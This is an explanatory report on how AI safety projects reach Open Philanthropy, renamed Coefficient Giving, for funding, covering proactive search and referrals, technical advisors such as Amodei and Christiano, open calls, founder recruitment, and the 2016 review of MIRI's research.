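# How AI safety projects reach Open Philanthropy for funding: referrals, technical advisors and open calls

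## How a grant begins at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on where to give and, in practice, picks most of the grants for them. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and has funded the field since 2015. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Projects reach its staff by three main routes. Staff look for projects themselves, with help from people they know; researchers who advise them on technical matters suggest topics and names; and the organisation occasionally publishes an open call that anyone can answer.

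The differences between these routes matter in practice to researchers who want funding. They also affect which ideas about AI safety get tried at all, because no other funder in the field has been spending on Open Philanthropy's scale. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an August 2026 digest whose figures are partly guesses from public records, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million. The next largest funder on its list is Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million.

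### Whose money it is

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Its employees researched and chose the grants, and the foundation supplied the money.

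The renaming was part of an attempt to change that. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025, it also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can pay into. Donors other than Good Ventures had supplied over $100 million in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of a total above $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which is perhaps a fifth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that most of the outside money had gone to global health. AI grants still depend largely on Good Ventures. A staff member's post from May 2026, *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, puts expected AI grants for that year at roughly $1 billion from Good Ventures, plus an unstated amount from dozens of other funders whom the staff advise.

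The couple also have a history with the AI companies, whose employees advise the organisation. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. They own no stake in OpenAI. They moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

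### The teams that make AI grants

Three teams matter most here.

- The technical AI safety team funds research into making AI systems more reliable and easier to control, such as tests for whether a model is scheming against its developers and methods for reading what goes on inside it.
- The AI governance and policy team funds work on policy, law, international coordination and strategy; its call for applications, *Request for Proposals*, also invited technical research that supports governance.
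- The capacity building team funds the fellowships, courses, career advice and conferences that bring people into the field.

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, the president, is the source of the examples for the technical and capacity building teams. In a 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving also lists a newer team, Short Timelines Special Projects. It works out what a funder should do if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives within a few years.

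The technical team's spending more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, though sources differ on the exact figures. While recruiting in late 2025, Open Philanthropy reported $40 million for 2024 and said it was "on track for over $130M" for 2025. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, later gave "$150M+" for 2025 in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising places on the team for its fellows. Berger's letter of March 2026 has the most exact figures, $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The lower 2024 figure probably comes from an earlier or narrower count.

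A 2026 figure for the technical team alone does not seem to be public. In September of that year, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave broader totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" together, with $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected for 2026. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year, but in August alone the staff committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is larger than the technical team's total giving in 2025, when the average technical grant was under $800,000.

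### The words for the routes

*Sourcing* is how a possible grant comes to a funder's attention. At Open Philanthropy, most sourcing is *proactive search*: staff look for projects themselves, through reading, conversations and contacts, instead of waiting for applications. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff typically find most grantees directly and run public calls only occasionally.

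A *referral* is a suggestion to consider a person or project, made by someone the staff know. Staff use referrals in their search, and many projects that grantmakers seem to have found themselves may have started with a casual remark.

*Active grantmaking* extends proactive search to projects that don't exist yet. Staff identify a gap and recruit or persuade someone to fill it, sometimes by founding an organisation. The May 2026 staff post describes the steps as finding the gap, headhunting a founder and helping the founder start quickly. Its examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, which is much of why the post calls for more grantmakers.

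A *technical advisor* is a researcher outside the grantmaking staff whom the funder consults on research topics, people or proposals. Advisors can help both to find projects and to evaluate them. For example, an advisor might refer a promising student to the staff and later review the student's proposal.

An *open call* is a public invitation to apply, usually titled "request for proposals" or RFP. An *unsolicited proposal* is a request for money that the funder did not invite, either individually or through an open call. Open Philanthropy has long said that it expects to fund very few of these. Unsolicited proposals are easily confused with applications to an open call, since both can come from strangers, but the applications count as invited because the call is addressed to everybody.

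The staff use coarser categories. The MATS page divides the technical team's work into "active" and "passive" grantmaking, and it counts both handling inbound proposals and writing RFPs as "passive". That label understates the work that goes into an RFP. According to the page, writing one section usually involves a long literature review and "gathering takes from lots of external people", so the staff's contacts help shape what strangers are later invited to propose.

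### From discovery to payment

Open Philanthropy's official description of its grant process covers every cause it funds, including farm animal welfare and AI, and individual teams depart from it. The process runs roughly as follows.

A grant begins when a *grant investigator*, the staff member who examines a proposal and recommends whether to fund it, learns of a person or project.

If the staff found the project, the investigator arranges a conversation to learn what the person does and what a grant might pay for. Applicants to an open call usually begin by sending an *expression of interest* (EOI), an application of a few hundred words that Open Philanthropy uses to decide whom to invite to write a full proposal.

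Sourcing ends and evaluation begins when an investigator starts to ask whether a particular project deserves money. On the search route, that happens around the first conversation, and in an open call it happens when somebody reads the expression of interest.

Searching for candidates already involves judging them. A grantmaker who hears of ten researchers and telephones three has in effect turned down the other seven, who will never know. In an open call, this screening happens after people apply, so rejected applicants know they applied and the funder can count them. This difference complicates any comparison of success rates between the two routes. People whom the staff sought out will tend to do well once a formal investigation starts, because the weakest candidates were screened out before anyone was keeping records.

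After a promising first conversation, the investigator may write a short note for a manager or other senior colleague, a stage that Coefficient Giving calls "Strong Interest". This is meant to avoid asking a grantee for detailed information when senior staff are unlikely to agree. Many grants skip the note, often because they are renewals of a similar size or "discretionary" grants, which certain senior staff can recommend from a small pool without the standard approval. Someone who has already sent a proposal through an open application may go directly to the approval stage.

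The next stage is the full proposal and its investigation. Applicants to an open call write the proposal when invited; for other grantees, the investigator gathers much the same material piece by piece. This material covers the planned work, the case for it, the likely difficulties, and what the grantee would do with a larger or smaller grant. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually need four to six months.

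If the case holds up, the investigator submits a longer write-up for conditional approval. The grant is effectively decided at this stage, often within a week or two. The company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself, so it then sends a formal recommendation to a sister entity, Coefficient Giving Advisors, or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The body that will pay the grant carries out its own legal checks.

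Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. This figure covers only what happens after staff approve a grant, so it is not an overall success rate. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and for American non-profits other than universities, 50 days for American universities, and 76 days for universities abroad.

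The AI teams have since sped up the earlier stages. The technical team changed its approval process for its 2025 open call to move faster. Coefficient Giving reports that by September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. In the most prominent example, the staff approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. The money will help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Such a quick process favors people who can get the first conversation. It also leaves less time for a weak first impression to improve, though a fast answer is surely better for applicants generally than a slow one.

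### A case that fits two routes

These definitions can overlap in practice. For example, a doctoral student might send in an expression of interest because their supervisor, who is one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, saw a new open call and urged them to answer it.

By the definitions above, this is an open-call application, because a public invitation brought the project to the staff. The supervisor has not contacted them, so there has been no referral. But the student might never have applied without the supervisor. If the supervisor also tells a grantmaker that a good application is coming, there is a referral as well, though the application form looks the same. The supervisor may even have helped choose the call's topics. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that the staff drew up the list of research areas for the 2025 technical call "in consultation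 with our technical advisors".

A workable rule would be to count each project under the route that first brought it to the staff's attention. But applying it requires knowledge of private emails and conversations, which outsiders don't have. Even the staff may not remember who first mentioned a name.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a public call for people willing to found AI safety organisations, but the staff are also recruiting talent scouts, offering a bounty for successful founder referrals, approaching people directly, and holding pitch days with other organisations. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates are invited to write a proposal, and especially strong ones may go straight to a pitch meeting. A founder whom a scout persuaded to apply could easily end up in the same pool of applicants as one who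 found the website alone. If Coefficient Giving later reports that Tailwind produced twenty new organisations, readers won't be able to tell from that total how many of the founders were strangers to the staff.

Renewals make it even harder to count grants by route. The staff know a group well by its second grant, even if it first got money through an open call. Renewals can also be very large. In 2026 the grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Each route's share of the money could therefore be quite different from its share of the grants.

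The public record does little to clarify this. Open Philanthropy once published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but stopped as it grew. Since the renaming, each fund has shown its own featured grants instead of listing them in one central database. The August 2026 digest counted 226 public AI safety grants for 2025, while Berger's letter credits the technical team alone with more than 200. Unless the other AI teams made very few grants that year, many grants never appeared on the public lists.

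## Referrals and the funder's own search

For years, Open Philanthropy told applicants on its how-to-apply page that it expected to find most funding opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals.

### The policy on unsolicited proposals

Open Philanthropy was using that wording by about 2023 and still used it in April 2024. It expected few unsolicited proposals to succeed, so it had no formal process for accepting them and warned that it might not reply. It refused them outright in immigration policy and macroeconomic stabilisation, but people could still send AI safety proposals uninvited. Applying to the main donors instead wouldn't have helped, because Good Ventures does not review unsolicited requests. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*, a profile for grantseekers, concluded that Open Philanthropy "isn't a particularly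 accessible funder".

The old policy invited readers to suggest a grant for their own project "or someone else's", so anybody could recommend a project, although staff would presumably give less weight to a suggestion from a stranger than to one from someone they knew.

By autumn 2026 the text was shorter and friendlier. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* attributes most grants to "proactive research" and does not mention networking. It says staff "rarely" fund unsolicited proposals, whereas the earlier text said they expected to fund "very few", and that they may not respond to every inquiry. It no longer includes the two outright refusals, the sentence about having no formal process, or the invitation to suggest other people's projects.

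I doubt much should be read into the missing word.

The same year, Coefficient Giving advertised for staff to work on global catastrophic risks. The advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, asked for people who would enjoy building "a broad professional network" and listed maintaining relationships in the field among their duties.

The list of open applications matters more to applicants. In autumn 2026 it included two calls from the AI fund, Project Tailwind and one for capacity building. A separate fund pays for career changes and graduate study. A professor who wanted $300,000 for experiments fit none of these very well. The AI governance team had closed its call by then, so a think tank with a policy project was in much the same position. Both would have to write in unsolicited or know someone who could refer them.

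Other parts of the organisation are more open to unsolicited proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund* welcomes them from people working on housing and economic growth. The science and global health research fund also reads them, and reportedly funds 1–2%. At that rate, a grantmaker reads 50 to 100 proposals for each one funded, which helps explain why a small team would prefer not to accept them. But the low rate is partly a result of the policy. People with good projects and other options have little reason to apply to a funder that discourages unsolicited proposals, so the ones it receives are probably worse than those an open invitation would attract.

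### From a suggestion to a proposal

The fullest account of how a suggestion becomes a grant is Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, which describes the process around the end of 2015, when she managed its logistics. Details have changed since, but the order of events is much the same.

A referral starts with someone who works in the field, such as a grantee, another funder or a researcher who advises the staff. According to Toner, the staff often heard of a grant "passively", when such a person told them about a project that matched their interests and needed money. In other cases the staff reached out themselves, more often when they had a specific project or an unusual angle in mind. So much of what the policy called proactive searching consisted of being well known and easy to talk to. Toner concluded that the staff should explain their priorities clearly, so that people would know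 what to send them.

At a minimum, the grantmaker learns from the referrer that the project exists, roughly what it is for, and that it needs money. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a list of questions for referrers, but their opinion of the person is probably the most valuable thing they can offer. Holden Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Projects, People and Processes* that the organisation's experience of hiring suggested that the only good way to evaluate people was to work with them for a long time. A supervisor who has worked with a researcher for three years can share what they have learned in a ten-minute call, though the grantmaker has to know the supervisor well enough to tell sincere praise from politeness.

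The *program officer*, the staff member responsible for grants in an area, then decides whether to pursue the opportunity. Toner left this decision to the officer's judgment, and an officer who isn't interested can let the matter drop.

An interested officer talks to the potential grantee and tries to learn some basics without taking much of anyone's time: how much money the project needs, what it could do with more or less, when the grantee needs an answer, who else might fund it, and what could go wrong. The possibility of other funding can change the size of the grant. Staff sometimes offered only part of the sum, partly to test their belief that nobody else would fund the project.

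At the next stage, "Strong Interest," the officer needs a senior colleague's permission to encourage the grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder-grantee dynamics responsibly* explains that prospective grantees can take even casual interest as encouragement to put a lot of work into a plan.

The two sides settle the details only after this permission, which is also when the officer usually asks for documents. In Toner's time, the staff might ask only for a short proposal or accept whatever the grantee had already written, and they wrote the case for the grant themselves. Toner thought this division of labour was more natural, because grantees otherwise spend long hours tailoring documents to funders with different interests.

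Referrals can save grantees work, a benefit that critics of networks sometimes overlook. A referred researcher might get a decision after a few conversations, while an applicant elsewhere would write twenty pages first. Referrals also give the program officer a lot of influence, because senior staff mostly hear the case in the officer's words. A researcher who writes well but interviews badly may therefore do worse by this route than by an open call.

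### Why the staff preferred to bet on people

Toner said the staff especially liked two kinds of grant. One kind went to a very capable person or group with a reasonable idea and too little money. If the person was strong enough, the staff didn't want to worry much about whether the idea looked strong to them, and treated it mainly as evidence that the person could use more funding. The other kind filled a gap in a field. Toner's examples included a grant to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, to support the first dedicated round of academic grants in what was then a new field.

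Neither kind required a track record or strong published evidence, so the staff relied heavily on their own judgment and that of people they trusted.

In June 2017, Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it at the time, argued that a few donors with a lot of money can't understand every project they might fund, so they have to delegate. He compared three ways of delegating, using research on malaria treatments as an example.

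- In a *project-based* approach, a program officer finds a research project and presents it to the donors, who judge it themselves.
- In a *people-based* approach, the donors choose an officer they trust and largely accept what the officer recommends, even if they don't know the details of the research.
- In a *process-based* approach, the donors invite proposals, have several reviewers score each one against fixed criteria, and combine the scores by a formula. Karnofsky's main example was the National Institutes of Health, the American government's funder of medical research.

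Karnofsky thought the people-based approach was best for "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. He objected to judging projects from the top, arguing that donors know less than officers, who know less than the people doing the work. Officers then tend to recommend grants they can easily justify, which may not be the ones they think best.

He set a numerical rule for how far the leadership should defer, which he described as an experiment. He and Cari Tuna, who together signed off on grants, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least 50% of an officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only needed to see how someone with more context might find the grants exciting. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, even if the grants made no sense to them, provided the possible harm was manageable. For an officer recommending $20 million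 a year, that last 10% was $2 million.

Karnofsky encouraged officers to treat their grantees in the same spirit, though he let them choose their own methods. This can produce a chain of trust in which the leadership trusts an officer, the officer trusts a senior researcher, and the researcher vouches for a former student whose work nobody in the leadership has looked at closely.

He acknowledged that the approach depends on choosing the right people, which is hard. Deferring to people also leaves room for arbitrary decisions "based on e.g. relationships rather than merit". And a funder that backs impressive people will tend to support those who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular, which fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's aim of finding neglected causes.

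His remedy was to keep asking officers and grantees detailed questions about their plans, to spot-check whether the trust was deserved. This should catch some weak projects that got in through friendship. But it can't help better projects that nobody mentioned, and missing those seems to be the more serious problem with finding grants through personal contacts.

Karnofsky's case against formal processes is weaker than his case for trust. He argued that applicants learn to write for the criteria, that the process is slow and unpredictable for them, and that averaging many reviewers' opinions weeds out unusual ideas. These claims are plausible, but he offered them as his own impression and gave no data. The objection to averaging applies only to funders that do it. An open call in which one investigator reads the applications and backs an unusual one is still people-based in Karnofsky's sense,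 but people the funder doesn't know can apply. He allowed for something like this himself, provided that experts designed the process carefully with hits in mind.

Neither post puts much emphasis on the staff time needed to read weak applications. This was probably the most important reason for AI safety, since Open Philanthropy had almost nobody to read them for most of its history.

### The people doing the searching

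In 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, Daniel Dewey was the only person there working on it full-time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Open Philanthropy also promised "significant time" from Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead, and said it already had too little management capacity.

Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, a post written to recruit grantmakers, gives the later history of the technical side. Her account and the 2016 plans together look like this:

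| Period | Who handled technical AI safety grants |
|---|---|
| From 2016 | Dewey full-time, with part of Beckstead's and Karnofsky's time |
| About 2019 to 2021 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson, later under Beckstead, with half of Asya Bergal's time |
| 2021 to 2022 | Karnofsky for the bigger grants, Bergal for the smaller ones |
| From late 2022 | Cotra |

Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky and Bergal covered their work until Karnofsky moved to other work and Bergal went full-time on capacity building. Cotra took over in October or November 2022 (she has given both months), just as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the researchers supported by its charitable fund lost their funding. Cotra spent her first few months rescuing their projects.

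For most of 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical safety research. The capacity building team made some related grants, mostly to people learning the field, but a proposal for a large new research group would have gone to her.

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, and by October 2023 she had recommended a similar amount for that year. Both figures were considerably higher than in the several years before, even though the area had more staff then. One person can recommend a lot of money if the grants are large, and renewing a grant to a group the funder already knows takes much less work than evaluating a new one.

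One person can't evaluate many applicants she doesn't know. After the FTX work, Cotra spent a large share of her time on existing commitments and on opportunities that established advisors referred to her. She held off on an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. So the shortage of staff affected who got considered more than it affected the total. A grantmaker who is short of time will look first at current grantees and people recommended by those she trusts, even if she doesn't prefer insiders.

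The same shortage affected how Cotra hired. She found her first team member through a private hiring round, which she described as much less work than a public one.

She expected that more staff could let technical giving "pretty readily double or more". It grew to $46 million in 2024, although it isn't clear from her post how much of the rise came from extra staff and how much from larger grants to the same groups. Her colleague Peter Favaloro was building a second technical grantmaking team to supplement Cotra's work. A few months before the 2025 open call, he wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back spending over the previous year or two. He attributed this partly to difficulty hiring technical grantmakers, and also mentioned a shortage of excellent projects ready to fund. By then he had hired several junior grantmakers, and the open call came only after they were in place.

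The technical team's current size does not seem to be public. The MATS page for its fellowship places lists four staff members as mentors, two of them program officers, and there may well be others. The wider organisation almost doubled in size in the two years to late 2025.

Even after adding staff, Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2026 advertisement that its biggest constraint was "people, not funding". Each grantmaker on its catastrophic risk teams was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and many directed over $50 million in their first year. The governance team alone directed more than $140 million in 2025. According to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, and the May 2026 round extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

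One commenter on that post doubted that staff were the problem and named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, which takes on temporary grantmakers to study the options for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

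The post's author gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. Some involve staff time, such as a renewal waiting in a queue or a group that has found new uses for money since its last grant. Others don't. A group may want more varied funders, or its extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. The commenter is therefore partly right, since more grantmakers would clear the queue but wouldn't close every gap that outsiders notice.

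The author also expected most of the new staff time, at least on his own team, to go to strategy and recruiting founders. Temporary grantmakers would be less useful for that work because they would lack context. So hiring more people won't necessarily make the funder more likely to read proposals from people it doesn't know.

### Recruiting founders

Active grantmaking has become a much bigger part of the work as staff have come to expect transformative AI sooner. The idea dates back to at least May 2015, when Good Ventures posted "Funder-Initiated Startups", an essay observing that funders seem to have started many major non-profits. Toner's advice to compare the organisations that could exist in a field with those that do expresses the same idea.

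Coefficient Giving has recently been hiring people specifically to help find founders. Its *Recruiter*, a job advertisement that closed on 23 November 2025, described support for founder searches as a new line of work for its recruiting team, which then had eight members. Two days later, another advertisement titled *Recruiter* (2025) offered "Active Grantmaking Support" as a separate job, with applications open until 7 December.

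The governance team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, was one of the teams that wanted the help. Its argument was that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. The gaps it had in mind that November included:

- policy work in important countries that funders have neglected
- software that would help AI companies detect and block the theft of their models
- better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis
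- a more robust system for tracking AI incidents
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty on AI.

A search begins when program staff decide that one of these gaps is important enough to fill and sketch an organisation that could fill it. The recruiter looks for possible founders and holds screening calls to see whether they are interested, capable and supportive of the plan. An executive search firm may help with specialised posts. Program staff run the later interviews. They then have to persuade the chosen person to accept the funding, and they reshape the project around that person's strengths and views.

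Here the funder has the idea and must persuade a founder to pursue it, which reverses the usual order of a grant. By the time a formal proposal exists, the staff have already spent months working toward the project's success, and this may make them more lenient in judging it.

The governance team offered $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire for the recruiter job, but suggesting a grant didn't qualify. Such rewards weren't limited to AI jobs. In *Coefficient Giving Partnerships Roles*, a message from May 2026, staff member Miriam promised the same sum for referring hires who would work with other donors. Project Tailwind's bounty for founders comes closer to paying for grant referrals, since a successful founder receives a grant.

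Founder searches may reach people whom no advisor or grantee would have mentioned. According to the recruiter advertisement, many strong candidates had only recently become interested in the risks of advanced AI and "aren't yet in our networks", and finding them was part of the job. But these newcomers join projects that the staff have already outlined, so they don't necessarily bring new ideas about what to work on.

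The technical team also emphasises active grantmaking. Under that heading, MATS lists helping new organisations get started and "conversations with potential grantees to pitch them on important neglected work". Fellows would also write short assessments of how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are, interviewing outside experts for them. Toner had used almost the same word as the team's "passive" to describe hearing about projects from contacts, so a referral that leads to a grant could count as active or passive, depending on whose terms are used.

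A third group, the Short Timelines Special Projects team, is the most directly involved. Its staff may write the proposal for a new organisation, recruit the founder and then help get the organisation running.

The results so far are hard to judge, because the May 2026 post reports "strong success" with creating new grantees but names none of them. In September, Coefficient Giving wrote that part of its job was to help create organisations that ought to exist, and that many people, especially employees of leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Project Tailwind is its largest public attempt to find such people. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists funding of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

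The same post gives early news of what is now called the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is founding with Coefficient Giving's money. The institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to 30 to 100 by September 2027. It would be a good test case for active grantmaking if Coefficient Giving's staff had recruited Tsimerman to found it, but the public accounts don't make clear who approached whom.

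## Technical advisors from the safety community and the labs

Open Philanthropy seems to have had technical advisors on AI before it had anyone working on AI full-time. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post explaining why AI would be a priority for 2016, Karnofsky argued that AI researchers were the best people to judge which technical problems looked tractable and which researchers had impressive records. The year before, Open Philanthropy had helped pay for another organisation's open call, which used a panel of experts. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had needed to choose the winners.

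### Who the advisors were

Open Philanthropy's own pages name four advisors from those early years: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

The earliest evidence is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), notes from two meetings that spring. The notes give Amodei and Steinhardt, but not Olah, the title "Scientific Advisor". Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarizes a conversation with Christiano that May. He thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field, even if some of its money sped up AI.

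*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) set out five technical problems that could lead to accidents with AI systems. In a blog post of the same title, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the paper's authors as "friends and technical advisors". He didn't say which four, but the paper's six authors include everyone Open Philanthropy named as an advisor later that year.

| Advisor | Where he worked or studied | When Open Philanthropy called him an advisor |
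|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Baidu in early 2015, Google Brain until mid-2016, then OpenAI | 2015, 2016, 2017 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford, where he was a doctoral student in 2015 | 2015, 2016 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain in June 2016 | 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student in 2015, then OpenAI by March 2017 | 2016, 2017 |

Amodei's last move, to OpenAI, came shortly before the end of August 2016, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) introduced him as a recent arrival there.

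Open Philanthropy paid at least one advisor. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that one applicant to the institute's open call was "a paid scientific advisor" and a friend of several staff. It doesn't name the person or give the fee. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published anything on whether it paid the other advisors.

Much less is public about the advisors since 2022. Staff consulted some advisors for the 2025 technical call but did not name them, and there does not seem to be a public list. It is unclear whether any of the original four still advise.

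Open Philanthropy's staff can also do more of this work themselves. Jake Mendel joined the technical team in November 2024, according to his staff profile, after working at Apollo Research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. An earlier hire from the safety community, Daniel Dewey, had helped the Future of Life Institute run its 2015 call before becoming Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, as the funder later noted.

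### Pointing staff to people and projects

An advisor who works in a field hears about promising students and new groups long before a grantmaker does. Ajeya Cotra, for example, used referrals from established advisors in 2023. Such referrals are probably advisors' greatest influence on who gets considered, but they leave little record.

Technical advisors can also advise on whole organisations. In early 2017, Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a company or other industrial laboratory that employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, a view based "in large part" on its technical advisors' opinions (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy's staff to be confident.

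Advisors can also tell staff whose opinion to trust. In one case, described below, an outside researcher's favourable review helped secure several million dollars, partly because a close advisor rated the reviewer as outstanding.

### Choosing research topics

The advisors' role in choosing research topics is better documented. In early 2016, staff were working with several advisors to identify the most important known technical problems, and Karnofsky hoped eventually to offer substantial funding for work on them. He planned to start the conversation with close contacts and then widen it. That June he recommended the *Concrete Problems* paper, which four of Open Philanthropy's advisors had helped write, to anyone who wanted to know what research the funder would be most excited to support.

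The AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students, drew on advisors more openly. Open Philanthropy gathered example topics for applicants from its technical advisors, whom it described as machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. Many of the suggestions fell under three headings:

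- reward learning, or teaching a system goals that are too complicated to write down
- reliability, or getting a system to behave well in situations unlike those it met in training
- interpretability.

The staff encouraged applications on other topics and warned that the papers they cited over-represented recent work, deep learning and "authors we have talked to". Their warning shows how contacts can shape a research agenda. A student whose supervisor knew the staff was more likely to find familiar papers on the list, and could more easily show how a project fitted.

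The same page lists Anthropic and Steinhardt's later lab at Berkeley among the groups working on alignment, so its description of the advisors may be older than the rest of the text.

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment projects could see which researchers had shaped some of the topics. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the call, credited Olah with writing its section on interpretability. Asya Bergal's index to the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), lists Steinhardt as a co-author of the section on measuring and forecasting risks. It also lists Owain Evans, another alignment researcher, for the section on truthful AI. These credits don't establish that any of them held a formal advisory role at the time.

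Open Philanthropy disclosed less about who wrote its 2025 technical call. The *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas drawn up with the unnamed advisors and describes the selection as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Stars mark the areas staff were especially eager to fund, and daggers mark three areas with a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy hasn't said whether advisors or staff assigned the daggers, which may matter to applicants with unorthodox agendas.

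Advice on topics probably has wider effects than advice on single proposals, because leaving a topic off the list may discourage dozens of people from applying, while a harsh review can get one application rejected.

### Assessing proposals

Amodei was helping to assess applications by 2015. The Future of Life Institute had nearly 300 applicants for about $6 million in grants. Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help. They and their colleagues concluded that the institute would have to turn down promising proposals for lack of money. Open Philanthropy eventually added $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects.

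The institute's own panel made the final selection, so Amodei's advice was mainly relevant to how much Open Philanthropy should add. But the applicants he helped review included Open Philanthropy's paid advisor. Christiano led one of the winning projects, though it is unclear from the grant page whether he was that advisor.

Applicants to the AI governance team's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, agreed that staff could share their applications with outside advisors for evaluation. They could choose whether staff also shared their materials with other potential funders, but the call gave them no such choice about advisors. The *Request for Proposals* also warned that a reply might take longer than three weeks if it depended on external advisors with limited time.

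The notice doesn't identify the advisors, so an applicant with a new idea, such as a way to audit AI companies, couldn't know whether a rival think tank would read it. Academic journals and public science funders often keep reviewers' names secret too, partly so that reviewers can be candid. But a researcher turned down by one public science agency can often try another, while a policy group rejected by Coefficient Giving has few other funders of similar size to approach.

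### The 2016 grant to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In 2016 most of its research concerned "agent foundations", a highly theoretical attempt to explain how a reliable AI system could reason about the world and itself. The work didn't fit neatly into any academic field and few people had the background to assess it, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually elaborate review, led by Nick Beckstead with much help from Dewey.

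MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favored work by newer staff, which would help show what an additional employee might contribute. This also reduced a conflict of interest, because Christiano might have collaborated on some of MIRI's older work.

Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers each, and the fourth had only one because qualified people were so hard to find. (That makes seven reviews from eight people, a difference Open Philanthropy doesn't explain.)

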